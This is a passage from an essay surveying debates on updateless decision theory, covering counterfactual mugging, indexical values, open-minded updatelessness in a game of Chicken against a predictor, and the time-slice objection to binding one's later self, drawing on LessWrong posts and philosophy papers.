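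In the same discussion, Demski gives an example of this kind, in which Omega threatens everything you hold dear unless you turn yourself into some other agent, X. You would probably do it, but that wouldn't show that X chooses well or that you choose badly. Demski suggests a narrower test, under which an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. This test excludes the threat but still counts against an updateful Clara, because she can foresee that she will learn "tails" in the ordinary way and refuse.

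But Clara has this regret only today. Tomorrow, after refusing, she will have $100 more than if she had paid, and will regret nothing. Treating today's regret as a fault in tomorrow's choice requires a principle that connects the two, such as Schwarz's suggestion that one can rationally carry out any plan one can rationally choose. This would imply that Clara can rationally pay, though perhaps not that she must. But the principle concerns how choices at different times fit together, so someone who rejects norms across time has little reason to accept it when the agent learns something between the plan and the act.

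The argument also depends on when the offer comes. Like a commitment, the pill loses its appeal once Clara has seen tails, or, if she is a causal theorist, once Omega has examined her. An agent that rewrites itself at noon will therefore prepare for later games, using its noon probabilities, but it won't pay for a toss it lost that morning. The Clara whom Omega created after the toss would never have accepted the pill. Given a suitable prior, an updateless theory requires payment in all these cases. Reflective consistency supports a weaker requirement, from the standpoint of an earlier self.

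Another comment under Demski's post proposes a route that doesn't involve self-modification. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility. In his theorem, an "act" can be any function from things the agent doesn't control to outcomes she cares about. Policies fit this description, so a rational agent should behave as if she were picking the best policy. But the axioms let an agent give some states a probability of zero, and they don't require Clara to keep heads at one half after tails. She can rank the policies of paying and refusing with heads at zero, and refusing then comes out ahead.

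### Better in every case or better on average

Demski's post mainly distinguishes two kinds of cases, and the requirement is easier to defend in one than in the other. Demski calls updateless reasoning "all-upside" when it benefits the agent in the situation she is in, and "mixed-upside" when it benefits other possible selves that she no longer believes exist.

Demski's example of the all-upside kind is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor and find out exactly what it predicted. An updateful agent may do this and then take both boxes, since she now knows what they contain. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can work out by more general reasoning that she will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who takes one box whatever her simulation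 shows gets $1,000,000.

Nobody has to average over a coin toss to see which policy is better here. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the advantage of paying depends on the probability p that the prior gives to heads:

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

By this standard the symmetric mugging is all-upside, because always paying beats never paying by $9,900 whatever p is.

| Advantage of the paying policy | p = 0 | p = ½ | p = 1 |
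|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | −$100 | $4,950 | $10,000 |
| Symmetric mugging | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |

One reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. The reader thought the real difference was that Clara goes on existing whatever she does, whereas the agent who simulates her predictor can choose differently and so make the situation she seems to be in impossible. Demski accepted the point and redescribed all-upside choices as ruling out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, and mixed-upside choices as ruling them out as part of a gamble.

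The requirement is more plausible for all-upside cases because people can accept it without agreeing on a prior. A causal theorist will still hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes, but that disagreement is about what depends on the agent's choice. Clara's case adds a disagreement about whether a possibility she has excluded should count. Demski notes that one can construct decision theories that handle the all-upside cases but not the others, and suspects that the two kinds need different mechanisms. The mechanism for all-upside cases could come with firm guarantees, while the one for mixed-upside cases would involve "messiness and compromise".

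The compromise is hardest when the uncertainty is about mathematics. As with the digit of pi, it isn't clear how much arithmetic Clara should ignore, and if she ignores too much she can't understand the game. Demski asks how many of the usual shortcuts for recognizing primes she may use if Omega's "coin" is whether some very large number is prime. One proposal in the discussion was for an agent to spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program and then run it. If the agent chooses too soon, its early beliefs may be so poor that it picks a terrible successor, but by waiting too long it learns too much to be updateless. Demski concludes that we may have to achieve reflective consistency without full updatelessness in mixed-upside cases, or give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what we wanted from it.

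### Caring about the other branch

Suppose instead that Clara pays because of what she wants now. She is certain that the coin landed tails, but she still cares to some extent about how things go in the heads branch. Let a dollar in the actual branch have a weight of 1 for her, and a dollar in the heads branch a weight of w. Paying costs her 100 and adds 10,000w, so it is worth it when

10,000w > 100

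or in other words when w is greater than 0.01.

This is ordinary maximization by a single time slice. The weight w is not a probability, so Clara doesn't have to pretend to be unsure about the coin. She needs no plan, and the Clara whom Omega created after the toss could make the same calculation. Like the game-show contestant in Doody's account, she acts on a desire she has when she chooses. But if w is 0, she should refuse, and she makes no mistake in refusing, because she has all the facts right and does what best serves her preferences.

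This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one. An updateless agent whose prior gives heads a probability of p behaves as if w were p/(1 − p), which is 0.01 when p is 1/101. For a fair coin, w is 1, so an updateless Clara acts as though she cared about both branches equally. A weight of 1 is much larger than one just above the threshold of 0.01.

| Weight on the heads branch | Net value of paying $100 | Most she would pay |
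|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | $400 | $500 |
| 0.01 | $0 | $100 |
| 0 | −$100 | $0 |

(The value in the first row is twice the usual $4,950 because each branch counts in full instead of by half.)

Suppose Omega asks for $2,000 instead of $100. Before the toss, Clara has no reason to favour one branch over the other, so the policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $2,000, or $4,000. If her concern for the heads branch falls to 0.05 when she sees tails, paying is then worth $500 − $2,000, or −$1,500. She will refuse, although before the toss she would have committed to paying if she could. She would still pay $100, so she looks updateless in the original case.

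She matches the updateless agent at every price only if learning "tails" doesn't change how much she cares about the heads branch. Some people may care in this way. But if a defender of updateless choice insists that everyone must keep the same weights when they learn something, they are imposing a norm across time, which the appeal to preferences was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Indexical values

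Most people's concern for the other branch seems to fade when they learn which branch they are in. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai considered three ways to design an agent that cares about itself more than others. The agent could value only its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner. It could start with a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

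An agent that values its own perceptions refuses to pay Omega, and so does one whose concern narrows as it learns. Neither is reflectively consistent. The agent with a built-in description of itself avoids this problem, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves. One reader thought people could manage without one, since a mind can refer to itself as "whoever this is."

A comment in the same discussion gives a simpler case, in which an egoist is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both future copies and hopes the chooser will pick the two units. Afterwards, the chooser is also an egoist and takes the one unit. The original would therefore like to change its preferences beforehand. The conflict arises because "me" covers both copies at first and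 only one of them later. It doesn't come from caring about unreal branches, since both copies exist.

Preferences of this kind are indexical because they refer to the agent's own position, such as what happens to me, here, in this branch. They need not be selfish. Clara might intend to give all her money to a hospital but care only about the patients who actually exist. She would then give the heads branch a weight of 0 and refuse to pay.

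By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that updateless theory was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven open problems, the first of which is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. According to Dai, updateless theory "solves" this problem only by assuming that the agent has no such values. It makes this assumption through the form of its utility function U, which in McAllister's formula assigns a number to a complete account of how all the world-programs run. In the mugging, that account includes a Clara who ends up with $10,100 after heads and a Clara who ends up with nothing after tails, but it doesn't mark which of them is "me". U could include a permanent bias toward one branch, but not a preference for whichever branch she turns out to be in.

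If Clara cares only about her own branch, she therefore can't state her preferences in the form the theory requires. This doesn't show that her preferences are irrational, and Dai thinks humans seem to have indexical values. If so, the theory's advice to pay doesn't yet apply to them.

Reflective consistency doesn't close this gap either. In the 2011 post, Dai distinguishes between freezing one's values and rewinding them. An AI whose concern narrows with each observation would judge by its current values and freeze them. A human might instead decide the narrowing was a mistake and try to restore her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Suppose Clara has just seen tails and gives heads a weight of 0. If she freezes her values, she refuses to pay for this toss, though she will pay in games that begin later.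 If she rewinds them to yesterday, she pays for this toss.

An agent who wants to protect her present values will freeze them. To rewind them, she must think that her earlier values were better, and her present preferences don't lead her to think so. Dai did not choose between freezing and rewinding, and mentioned a third possibility, keeping one's "irrational" decision theory because one values having a theory that isn't too alien.

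### Paying because it is right

McAllister suggested a motive for paying that doesn't require caring about unreal branches. *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) describes three ways an updateless agent might think when it hands over the $100. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real and itself as acting in all of them. It might believe that only one world is actual but still care about the others. Or it might care only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is right, meaning that the act maximizes a fixed function built into the agent. McAllister compares this last kind of agent to a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules or duties and not by their consequences.

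For this agent, the one-half in the calculation is just a number in the procedure that defines right action, and no longer expresses a belief about the coin. If Clara thinks this way, she is satisfied because she did the right thing, even though she knows that the money is gone and that nobody in any other branch is better off. McAllister concludes that Omega can't truly mug her, because it would have to ask her to give up utility instead of dollars, and she gets all the utility she could hope for by acting rightly.

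Readers objected that one could describe any agent this way. For example, an agent that always takes the first option on a list could regard doing so as the essence of rightness. Another reader thought the description just treats the whole agent as a black box and labels it the approved way to compute. McAllister changed the post's title from "UDT agents are deontologists" to the current one, and explained that the post offered a way of understanding updateless agents and made no claim about what they are really doing.

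The proposal answers the question about time slices, because Clara's wish to act rightly belongs to her at the moment of choice, and she can act on it without deferring to her past self. But the objection about the opaque box shows that her wish to maximize her function doesn't explain why the number in it should be one half and not zero. A second deontologist whose built-in function used updated probabilities would be just as satisfied after refusing.

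### Where the weights come from

The calculation with w also assumes that Clara should multiply the gain in each branch by a weight and add up the results. Nesov has questioned this. The usual arguments for expected utility are about coherence between decisions. For example, they count against someone who pays for each of three trades and ends up with the pie she started with. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decision to cohere with. Nesov infers that such an agent has no reason to have preferences of the expected-utility form.

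Suppose Clara ranks policies by their worst result. At worst, she loses $100 with a policy of paying and nothing with a policy of refusing, so she chooses to refuse and sticks to that policy after the toss. She never re-evaluates her policy in light of what she learns, yet she doesn't pay Omega. One could still impose axioms like Savage's on her preferences among policies, but they would need a defence that doesn't rely on her separate choices being consistent with each other.

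If she does use weights, she needs an account of what they measure. Dai took up this problem in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), four months after proposing the original theory. Suppose that probabilities are weights on possible worlds. If only one world is real, a world's weight might measure how strongly she believes that it is the real one. If all the worlds are real, the weight might measure how strongly she believes that she is in that world, how real the world is, or how much she cares about it. Dai leaned toward the last interpretation. A probability enters the expected-utility formula only as a multiplier of utility, and ½ × $10,000 is the same number whether the half stands for a degree of belief or a degree of concern.

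Dai preferred it because every interpretation involves something arbitrary, and arbitrariness is awkward in a belief, whereas people may be allowed to have arbitrary values. Any particular prior contains some information, even though a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance. For example, if we weight worlds by the simplicity of the programs that generate them, the weights depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Dai admitted that treating the choice as a value might only add another hard problem to "values", where nobody may ever solve it. The 2023 list still includes a related question: if different approaches to reasoning about one's own place in the world are really different preferences, where are these preferences supposed to come from?

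One reader of the 2009 post asked why people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish, if the weights are a matter of preference. Dai replied that hardly anyone has such preferences, because people also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those better. Dai asked whether the reader would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real.

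Most people wouldn't. But this reply describes what people care about, and it gives someone who really does care only about the lucky worlds no reason to change. Clara is in the same position with respect to the heads branch. Paying fits her preferences if she cares about that branch, but if she doesn't, the appeal to preferences gives her no reason to start.

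## When the prior is revised, 2023 to 2025: the earlier self's standpoint or the present self's reconstruction

The weights in an updateless calculation, whether they measure belief or concern, could be the probabilities the agent actually had at some earlier time or the ones she now thinks she should have had. For Clara the choice makes little difference, because she would always have called the coin fair. It matters when an agent thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. Her earlier probabilities don't cover it, so if they govern her choice, she must ignore the possibility because she once overlooked it. Her past self would then have real authority over her. If she instead uses the probabilities she now thinks she should have had, she chooses the standpoint in the present.

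Philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth, and it differs from learning by evidence. Suppose a cook whose cake has burned is certain that either the oven or the timer is broken. Conditionalization can only remove possibilities and rescale the probabilities of the rest, so if she revises her beliefs in no other way, she will always be certain of this. When it occurs to her that the recipe might contain a misprint, she needs new probabilities that conditionalization can't supply.

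*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes two ways an updateless agent might respond when she becomes aware of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to her plan. An open-minded agent uses her present judgment to work out what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the best policy by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, while still unaware of important possibilities.

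### Chicken against a predictor

Their main example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. In this version, Greta's opponent moves first. He predicts perfectly how she would respond to each of his moves, and picks the move that is best for him. If she would drive on even after seeing him drive on, he swerves, and she loses nothing. If she would swerve, he drives on, and she loses 1. If they crashed, she would lose 10.

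He might also be what Macé and colleagues call "crazy", meaning that he drives on no matter what Greta would do. Such a driver need not be irrational, since he might have committed himself because of an idea of fairness that she has never considered. Let p be the prior probability that he is crazy.

| What Greta does if he drives on | Result if he is normal | Result if he is crazy | Value by the prior |
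|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0, because he swerves | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is therefore the better policy when p is greater than 1/10. An updateful Greta who sees him drive on will swerve whatever p is, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. An updateless Greta who thinks there is a 5% chance that he is crazy drives on, because she loses only 0.5 on average with that policy. If he drives on too, she knows he is crazy, since a normal driver would have swerved, but she still drives into him.

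Suppose Greta has never thought of crazy drivers. By her prior, the policy of driving on is worth 0, so she adopts it. Then the other driver drives on, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy, and if he is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If she settles on 50%, driving on was worth −5 all along, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, she drives on, as she would if she were closed-minded.

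The open-minded Greta is still updateless. She asks how likely she should have thought it, before the driver moved, that he was crazy, not how likely it is now that he has driven on. She may find it hard to separate the two questions in practice, because she thought of crazy drivers only when she saw him drive on. If seeing this also leads her to choose a higher p, she has updated on it.

### Opponents who take advantage of revision

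If a normal driver knows that driving on will make Greta think of crazy drivers and settle on one half, he can foresee that she will then swerve. He therefore drives on, and she loses 1. Had she been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues call the open-minded Greta exploitable because an opponent can gain by making her aware of something, leaving her worse off against him than she would have been under her old policy.

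They also describe an agent who revises her policy except where doing so would make her exploitable. In this game, she has to keep driving straight. But by the revised prior, driving straight is worth −5, while another policy is worth −1. Whenever Greta's revised p is above 1/10, the best policy ex ante is exploitable, and the only unexploitable policy is worse. An open-minded agent therefore can't always have a policy that is both optimal ex ante and unexploitable.

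Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best ex ante. In discussion of their post, a defender argued that a Greta who had known about crazy drivers from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and a normal driver would have taken advantage of her in the same way. She is therefore no worse off than someone who was fully aware all along. A critic replied that this still rewards opponents for behaving strangely. They can commit to an outlandish strategy, wait for Greta to add it to her prior, and benefit when she decides she should have planned to give in. The defender answered that opponents gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know in advance. That is true of genuine possibilities, but someone who tells Greta about crazy drivers to make her swerve still gains by it.

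### Reconstructing a prior

One reader summed up the open-minded agent as someone who cannot commit her future self to anything and just does what she would have committed herself to under a reconstructed prior. The reader noted that this resembles Meacham's theory, and the resemblance is closest in the version that uses ur-priors. On this reading, Greta needs only a present opinion about what her earlier opinion of other drivers should have been, not loyalty to the opinion she actually held.

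Another reader distrusted the reconstruction because it seems to require Greta to remove what she has learned from experience and keep what she could have worked out by reasoning. The two may not separate cleanly. Even if they do, people go on reasoning, so the reconstructed prior keeps changing, and opponents may be able to influence how it changes. When the uncertainty is about mathematics, as with the digit of pi, there is no agreed way to say what the prior should have been.

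Ordinary uncertainty raises a similar difficulty. Under a proposal called reverse Bayesianism, someone who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between her probabilities for the old ones the same. If the cook thought the oven twice as likely to be at fault as the timer, she should still think so after she considers the misprint. But this rule doesn't determine how probable the misprint is. It helps Greta even less, because she had considered only normal drivers, and a p of 5% satisfies the rule as well as a p of one half. Macé and colleagues also report the objection that a new possibility can be relevant to how the old ones compare, in which case the rule itself is wrong.

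The difficulty appears throughout the wider literature. *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows* (2022) shows that arguments which all support the same norms for responding to evidence support several different norms for awareness growth, some apparently too weak and others too strong. By contrast, de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that standard Bayesian theory can handle awareness growth without amendment, because becoming more aware means drawing finer distinctions. If that is right, Greta's old prior may already have covered crazy drivers under some broader description, and the gap between the prior she had and the one she should have had would be smaller than it looks. She would still have to decide how much of the broader possibility's probability to assign to crazy drivers.

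Revision can also weaken the guarantee that a learner will end up with true beliefs. Macé and colleagues take the word "open-minded" from a theory of statistical learning by Wenmackers and Romeijn, which lets the learner add hypotheses along the way. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this theory loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that the learner's opinions will merge with the true hypothesis, and they propose a version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

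### The cost of keeping a bad prior

Closed-mindedness is a more obvious problem, because an updateless agent inherits every fault in her prior. Someone who updates can abandon a foolish opinion when the evidence goes against it, but an updateless agent responds to the same evidence in whatever way looked best under that opinion. Defenders answer that she never has a reason to avoid information, since she reacts to it as her past self would have wanted. But this is reassuring only to someone who trusts her past self to have considered the right possibilities.

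She also can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Opponents can influence that decision by influencing what she learns, unless it doesn't depend on what she has learned, in which case she is going by her prior. In Chicken, each of two updateless drivers may therefore want to commit to driving on before learning anything about the other, and they crash if both do.

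The earlier the prior, the worse it is likely to be. Some accounts place the standpoint before the agent existed, when she would have known nothing except what pure reason can establish. If the prior also covers mathematics, she might follow a foolish strategy forever because she was once wrong about a calculation. In an alternative discussed in 2025, an updateful evidential theorist uses everything she now knows to choose the policies she will bind herself to from now on. But she can still have a bad prior, because she may start binding herself as soon as she exists, when she knows almost nothing.

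### Paying every week for the same coin

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for a compromise, beginning with an extended version of the mugging. Clara has paid Omega her $100. A week later Omega comes back, explains that it is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid on tails.

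Every payment is as good a bet under the prior as the first, so an updateless Clara never stops paying. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 over a result she has known for almost two years. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will begin to feel foolish. One reader felt no such discomfort, and another pointed out that the case is like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The second reader has a point, since repetition raises the stakes without adding a new reason to refuse. Demski later agreed that the example mostly appeals to people who already share the intuition.

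Demski's other argument is about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world she lives in, but such a prior includes many strange worlds. One of them might contain lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to act updatefully. Like No-mega, the lizards can make an updateless Clara refuse to pay Omega. An updateful agent who finds herself on Earth gives the lizards less and less weight, while an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight.

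One remedy Demski considers is a standpoint that lags behind the agent's evidence but eventually includes every fact. Suppose Clara always chooses policies by the probabilities she had a year ago. She pays Omega for 52 weeks and then stops, because by then her year-old probabilities reflect the result of the toss. Demski doesn't endorse this as a requirement of rationality. The rule also makes Clara defer to last year's opinions, so it would need a diachronic norm unless she had some present reason to prefer them.

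Demski's argument for revising the prior begins with people who want an AI to act on their prior. They have narrowed it down to two candidates but can't tell which is theirs, though the AI will be able to. If the AI stays updateless about which prior is right, it may follow a policy that is disastrous according to the right one, so they would want it to find out and use that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position with respect to themselves, because they are still working out which prior they should use. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that an agent must trust the prior she has. Demski replies that the agent can expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones without knowing in detail what they will be.

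### A fair prior

Demski also suggests choosing the weights by bargaining. In a small example, Clara has $500 and Omega will visit five times. The policy is chosen as if her heads and tails branches were negotiating over it, using a standard rule that maximizes the product of their gains. If failing to agree would leave both with nothing, the rule maximizes the product of their final wealth.

| Times Clara pays on tails | Final wealth if heads | Final wealth if tails | Product |
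|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Clara pays twice and then refuses. The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops the idea but starts instead from the policy an updateful agent would follow, so no hypothesis may do worse than it would have done under that policy. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, Clara never pays, because paying can only lose money under tails. If a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under that hypothesis, and she pays. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* accepts that the result depends on how the hypotheses are divided. With one all-inclusive hypothesis, the rule is ordinary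 updateless theory, and with very fine divisions it becomes completely updateful.

Demski calls the resulting weights a fair prior, in contrast to the honest prior that reflects what the agent believes. A fair prior doesn't have to match anything Clara believed before the toss, so using it doesn't mean obeying her past self. But she then needs a reason to care about fairness between hypotheses when she knows that one of them is false. The rule also fails when any gain under one hypothesis is a loss under the other, because the product can then never rise above zero and the rule can't distinguish a good policy from the starting point.

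### Stability after revision

*Coherent Care* treats the need for someone to supply the prior as a real drawback of updateless theory, and asks what an agent's prior is in real life. One of its suggestions is to make the prior part of the agent's present state of mind, alongside her updated probabilities. Greta would then have two sets of probabilities, one for what she believes and one for ranking policies, and could revise the second as she became aware of more. She would not have to obey an earlier self, so even a Greta who came into existence at the wheel could use this arrangement.

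This freedom puts Greta at a disadvantage in the game against the normal driver. He swerves if she is closed-minded, because nothing he does will change her policy, but drives on if she is open-minded, because her policy then depends on what she will think when she sees him coming. Her original plan was worth having only if she would keep to it after reconsidering, and an open-minded agent can't guarantee that she will.

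Macé and colleagues therefore ask when an open-minded agent would want to make herself closed-minded. She might do so to save effort, because she expects to acquire beliefs or preferences she now rejects, or because others respond better to a policy they can easily predict. Greta could lock her steering wheel before the game, which would bind her later self without needing a norm of rationality. But she would have to lock it before she had thought of crazy drivers, and she would crash if she met one.

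## The time-slice objection to updateless choice, and the replies up to 2026

A lock on the steering wheel would give Greta's earlier self control over her later one, but it wouldn't give her any authority. DiGiovanni thinks control is all an earlier self can have. His argument builds on Hedden's view that, in questions of rationality, a person's time slices are related in much the same way as different people are. Here is the argument as it applies to Fay, who faces two transparent boxes:

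1. On Monday, Fay hasn't yet seen the boxes. On Tuesday, she sees that both are full. The two Fays want the same things but have different evidence, and neither perspective is privileged, so they are two different deciders.
2. What Tuesday's Fay ought to do depends on Monday's Fay only in the way it would depend on any other agent she might need to coordinate with.
3. Monday's Fay may have some means of forcing Tuesday's Fay to leave the small box behind. Merely intending that she leave it doesn't force her to. It doesn't oblige her to either, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.
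4. Tuesday's Fay is certain that the million is there, and nothing she decides can make this more likely.
5. Leaving the small box is the best policy only from a standpoint that is uncertain about the contents, and Fay no longer occupies that standpoint.
6. Unless something forces her to leave the small box, she should therefore take both.

Steps 1 to 3 deny that Monday's Fay has authority over Tuesday's. Someone could accept them and still think Tuesday's Fay should rank policies by a prior, if she has her own reason to. Step 5 excludes this only if a person's own perspective consists of her updated probabilities. DiGiovanni accuses people who praise the policy of begging the question, because it makes the most money only when judged by the prior. They could reply that his step 5 begs the question too. But his position is easier to defend, since everyone agrees that Fay's updated probabilities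 are hers, and he sees no independent reason to measure her success from any other perspective.

One might object that step 3 proves too much. Some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so if intentions had no force, people could hardly do anything. DiGiovanni replies that usually either nothing relevant changes in the meantime, or the intention produces the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. People also get their later selves to do things they won't want to do by changing how those things will feel. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who promised to keep a secret will feel guilty if she tells it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine psyching himself up so much that he would feel worse about taking both open boxes in front of him than about taking one.

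### Where the earlier self's support runs out

DiGiovanni concedes that Monday's Fay might do well to convince herself that updateless choice is rational. This is consistent with his view, because time-slice rationality is a standard for judging choices, and people may sometimes do better by that standard if they don't believe in it. When he also posted the essay in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* on LessWrong, a reader doubted even this concession, because we don't usually think it good when someone gets confused and starts serving our interests as a result. Monday's Fay might likewise not want the million if she could get it only by misleading Tuesday's Fay.

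Even with the concession, an updateless theory has only as much support as an earlier self had reason to give it. DiGiovanni describes three areas where he thinks this support is lacking.

One is anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that we exist, or exist at a particular place and time. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. On one common view, the self-indication assumption, she should be two-thirds confident of tails whenever she wakes, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

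Suppose Beauty holds this view and is also an evidential theorist, so she expects to make the same choice at every waking. On Sunday, she accepts an even bet of $2.50 on heads, which is fair. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She values accepting at

⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3 = $0.33

and therefore accepts.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$2.50 | −$2.50 |
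| Bets on waking | −$3.00 | +$2.00 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

On Sunday, Beauty would have wanted to bind herself to refuse the later bets, since by Sunday's probabilities they lose 50 cents on average. Now suppose there was no Sunday, and someone instead tosses a coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails, each of whom gets the same offer. In this case, no earlier self existed who would have wanted to bind anyone. DiGiovanni complains that people appeal to updatelessness or to sure losses to defend views about what to believe even in cases like this.

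Beauty might have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on Sunday. She counts tails as more probable because it involves two wakings, and then doubles the winnings on tails because she expects to choose the same way at both. If this is double counting, she can recognize the mistake when she wakes. Clara doesn't have this reason in the mugging, because there is only one of her in each branch.

Logical facts are another problem. An earlier Clara may have been unsure about a digit of pi, but DiGiovanni points out that no earlier self "floated around in a void" before finding out whether she would exist. In a separate thread, DiGiovanni suggests that people ignore logical facts because they think of themselves as algorithms with instances in many possible worlds. He considers algorithms abstractions that we use to describe physical processes. Dai replied that treating the agent as an algorithm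 seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. But Dai admitted not knowing how to apply this to humans, who don't know their own source code, and was somewhat suspicious of the approach for that reason.

The remaining problem is commitments that never took effect. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions. If Ben merely intends to pay, and the driver can see that he might still decide otherwise, his intention may not get him a ride. People who make sacrifices to keep a commitment like this may not be getting its benefits.

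### Standpoint and authority

Defenders of updateless theories often write as though the earlier self had authority over the later one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe updateless decision theory as recommending "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Replying to Martín Soto's criticism of updatelessness, Yudkowsky described learning as reacting to new information the way one's past self would want.

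Taken literally, these descriptions are open to DiGiovanni's objection, since Clara can ask why she should care what her past self wanted. But Yudkowsky added that an updateless mind denies that rational choice ever meant doing what is best in the one branch where the agent ends up. This claim is about how to judge an act, and it would apply equally to an agent with no past.

Updatelessness is a view about the standpoint from which an agent chooses her policy, and it doesn't by itself settle what should happen if she later disagrees with her plan. Resoluteness is a view about whether her earlier plan or her later judgment should prevail when they conflict. A resolute agent updates her beliefs like anyone else but still carries out the plan. An agent can be both updateless and resolute if she chooses a policy by her prior and then sticks to it even when she would no longer choose it.

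Suppose Clara planned before the toss to pay Omega, and the coin has landed tails. She might have revised her prior since then, perhaps because she thought of No-mega, and so now see refusing as the better policy.

| How Clara ranks policies now | If her plan prevails | If her present ranking prevails |
|---|---|---|
| By the same prior as before | Pay | Pay |
| By a revised prior that favours refusing | Pay | Refuse |
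| By her updated probabilities | Pay | Refuse |

If Clara still uses the same prior, her plan and her present ranking agree, so it doesn't matter which of them has authority. DiGiovanni's point that intentions don't bind therefore doesn't count against her. He has to argue instead that she uses the wrong standpoint.

Greene defends the opposite view in *Rationality and Success*. Standard decision theory requires people to privilege their perspective at the time of decision, and Greene argues that this tends to make them less successful than they could be. DiGiovanni could ask whose probabilities Greene uses to measure success.

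Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments about authority. Some defend not reconsidering one's plans. Others, like Gauthier's, defend following a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against one's current preferences. Suppose Clara updates her probabilities but had planned to pay. If such arguments succeed, they could give her a justification for paying. A defence of not reconsidering would not give her one if she had no plan.

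### Why not just pay?

Carlsmith has an argument that seems to make the question of authority unnecessary. Suppose that in the desert Ben could rig a bomb to blow off his arm in town unless he paid the driver. He would do it, because it would get him rescued. Carlsmith then asks why Ben shouldn't skip the trouble and expense of the bomb and just pay. The same question applies to Ben's $200 contract.

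On Hedden's account of options, Ben can't "just pay" while in the desert. He can only decide to set up the bomb or to form an intention that may or may not last. Once in town, he can pay, but he no longer gains anything by it. DiGiovanni compares Ben to Ben's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She finds him safe in town with the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone but demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it, since her son is already safe.

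The comparison shows that caring about the rescue isn't enough to give someone a reason to pay for it afterwards. But it leaves out the driver's prediction, since nothing in DiGiovanni's story suggests that the driver rescued Ben because of what his mother would do. Suppose instead that the driver took him to town only because she foresaw that his mother would burn $5 when asked. Judged from before the rescue, the mother's willingness to burn $5 saves her son's life, so an updateless mother burns it. She made no plan in the desert, so if she has a reason to burn the money, it can't be loyalty to her past self. Ben's reason to pay might not depend on loyalty either. A time-slice critic will still say that she should keep her $5, because her son is already safe.

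Carlsmith recognizes that gratitude and promises may influence our judgments about the original case, and suggests a version without them. A mean machine without consciousness drives Ben to town. It wants him to burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before he reaches a cash machine. Ben has nobody to thank or repay, so his reason for burning the money has to come from the merits of the policy.

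Carlsmith also suggests that Ben could learn to make commitments and keep them, a skill he could use anywhere, even when no bomb is available. If practice changes what Ben will do in town, time-slice critics can recommend it for the same reason they would recommend the bomb. They disagree with defenders of resolute choice only about what Ben should do if he reaches town and can still choose. Carlsmith suspects that much of this disagreement is about whether to call paying "rational", though Ben still has to decide whether to pay.

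### Commitment theory

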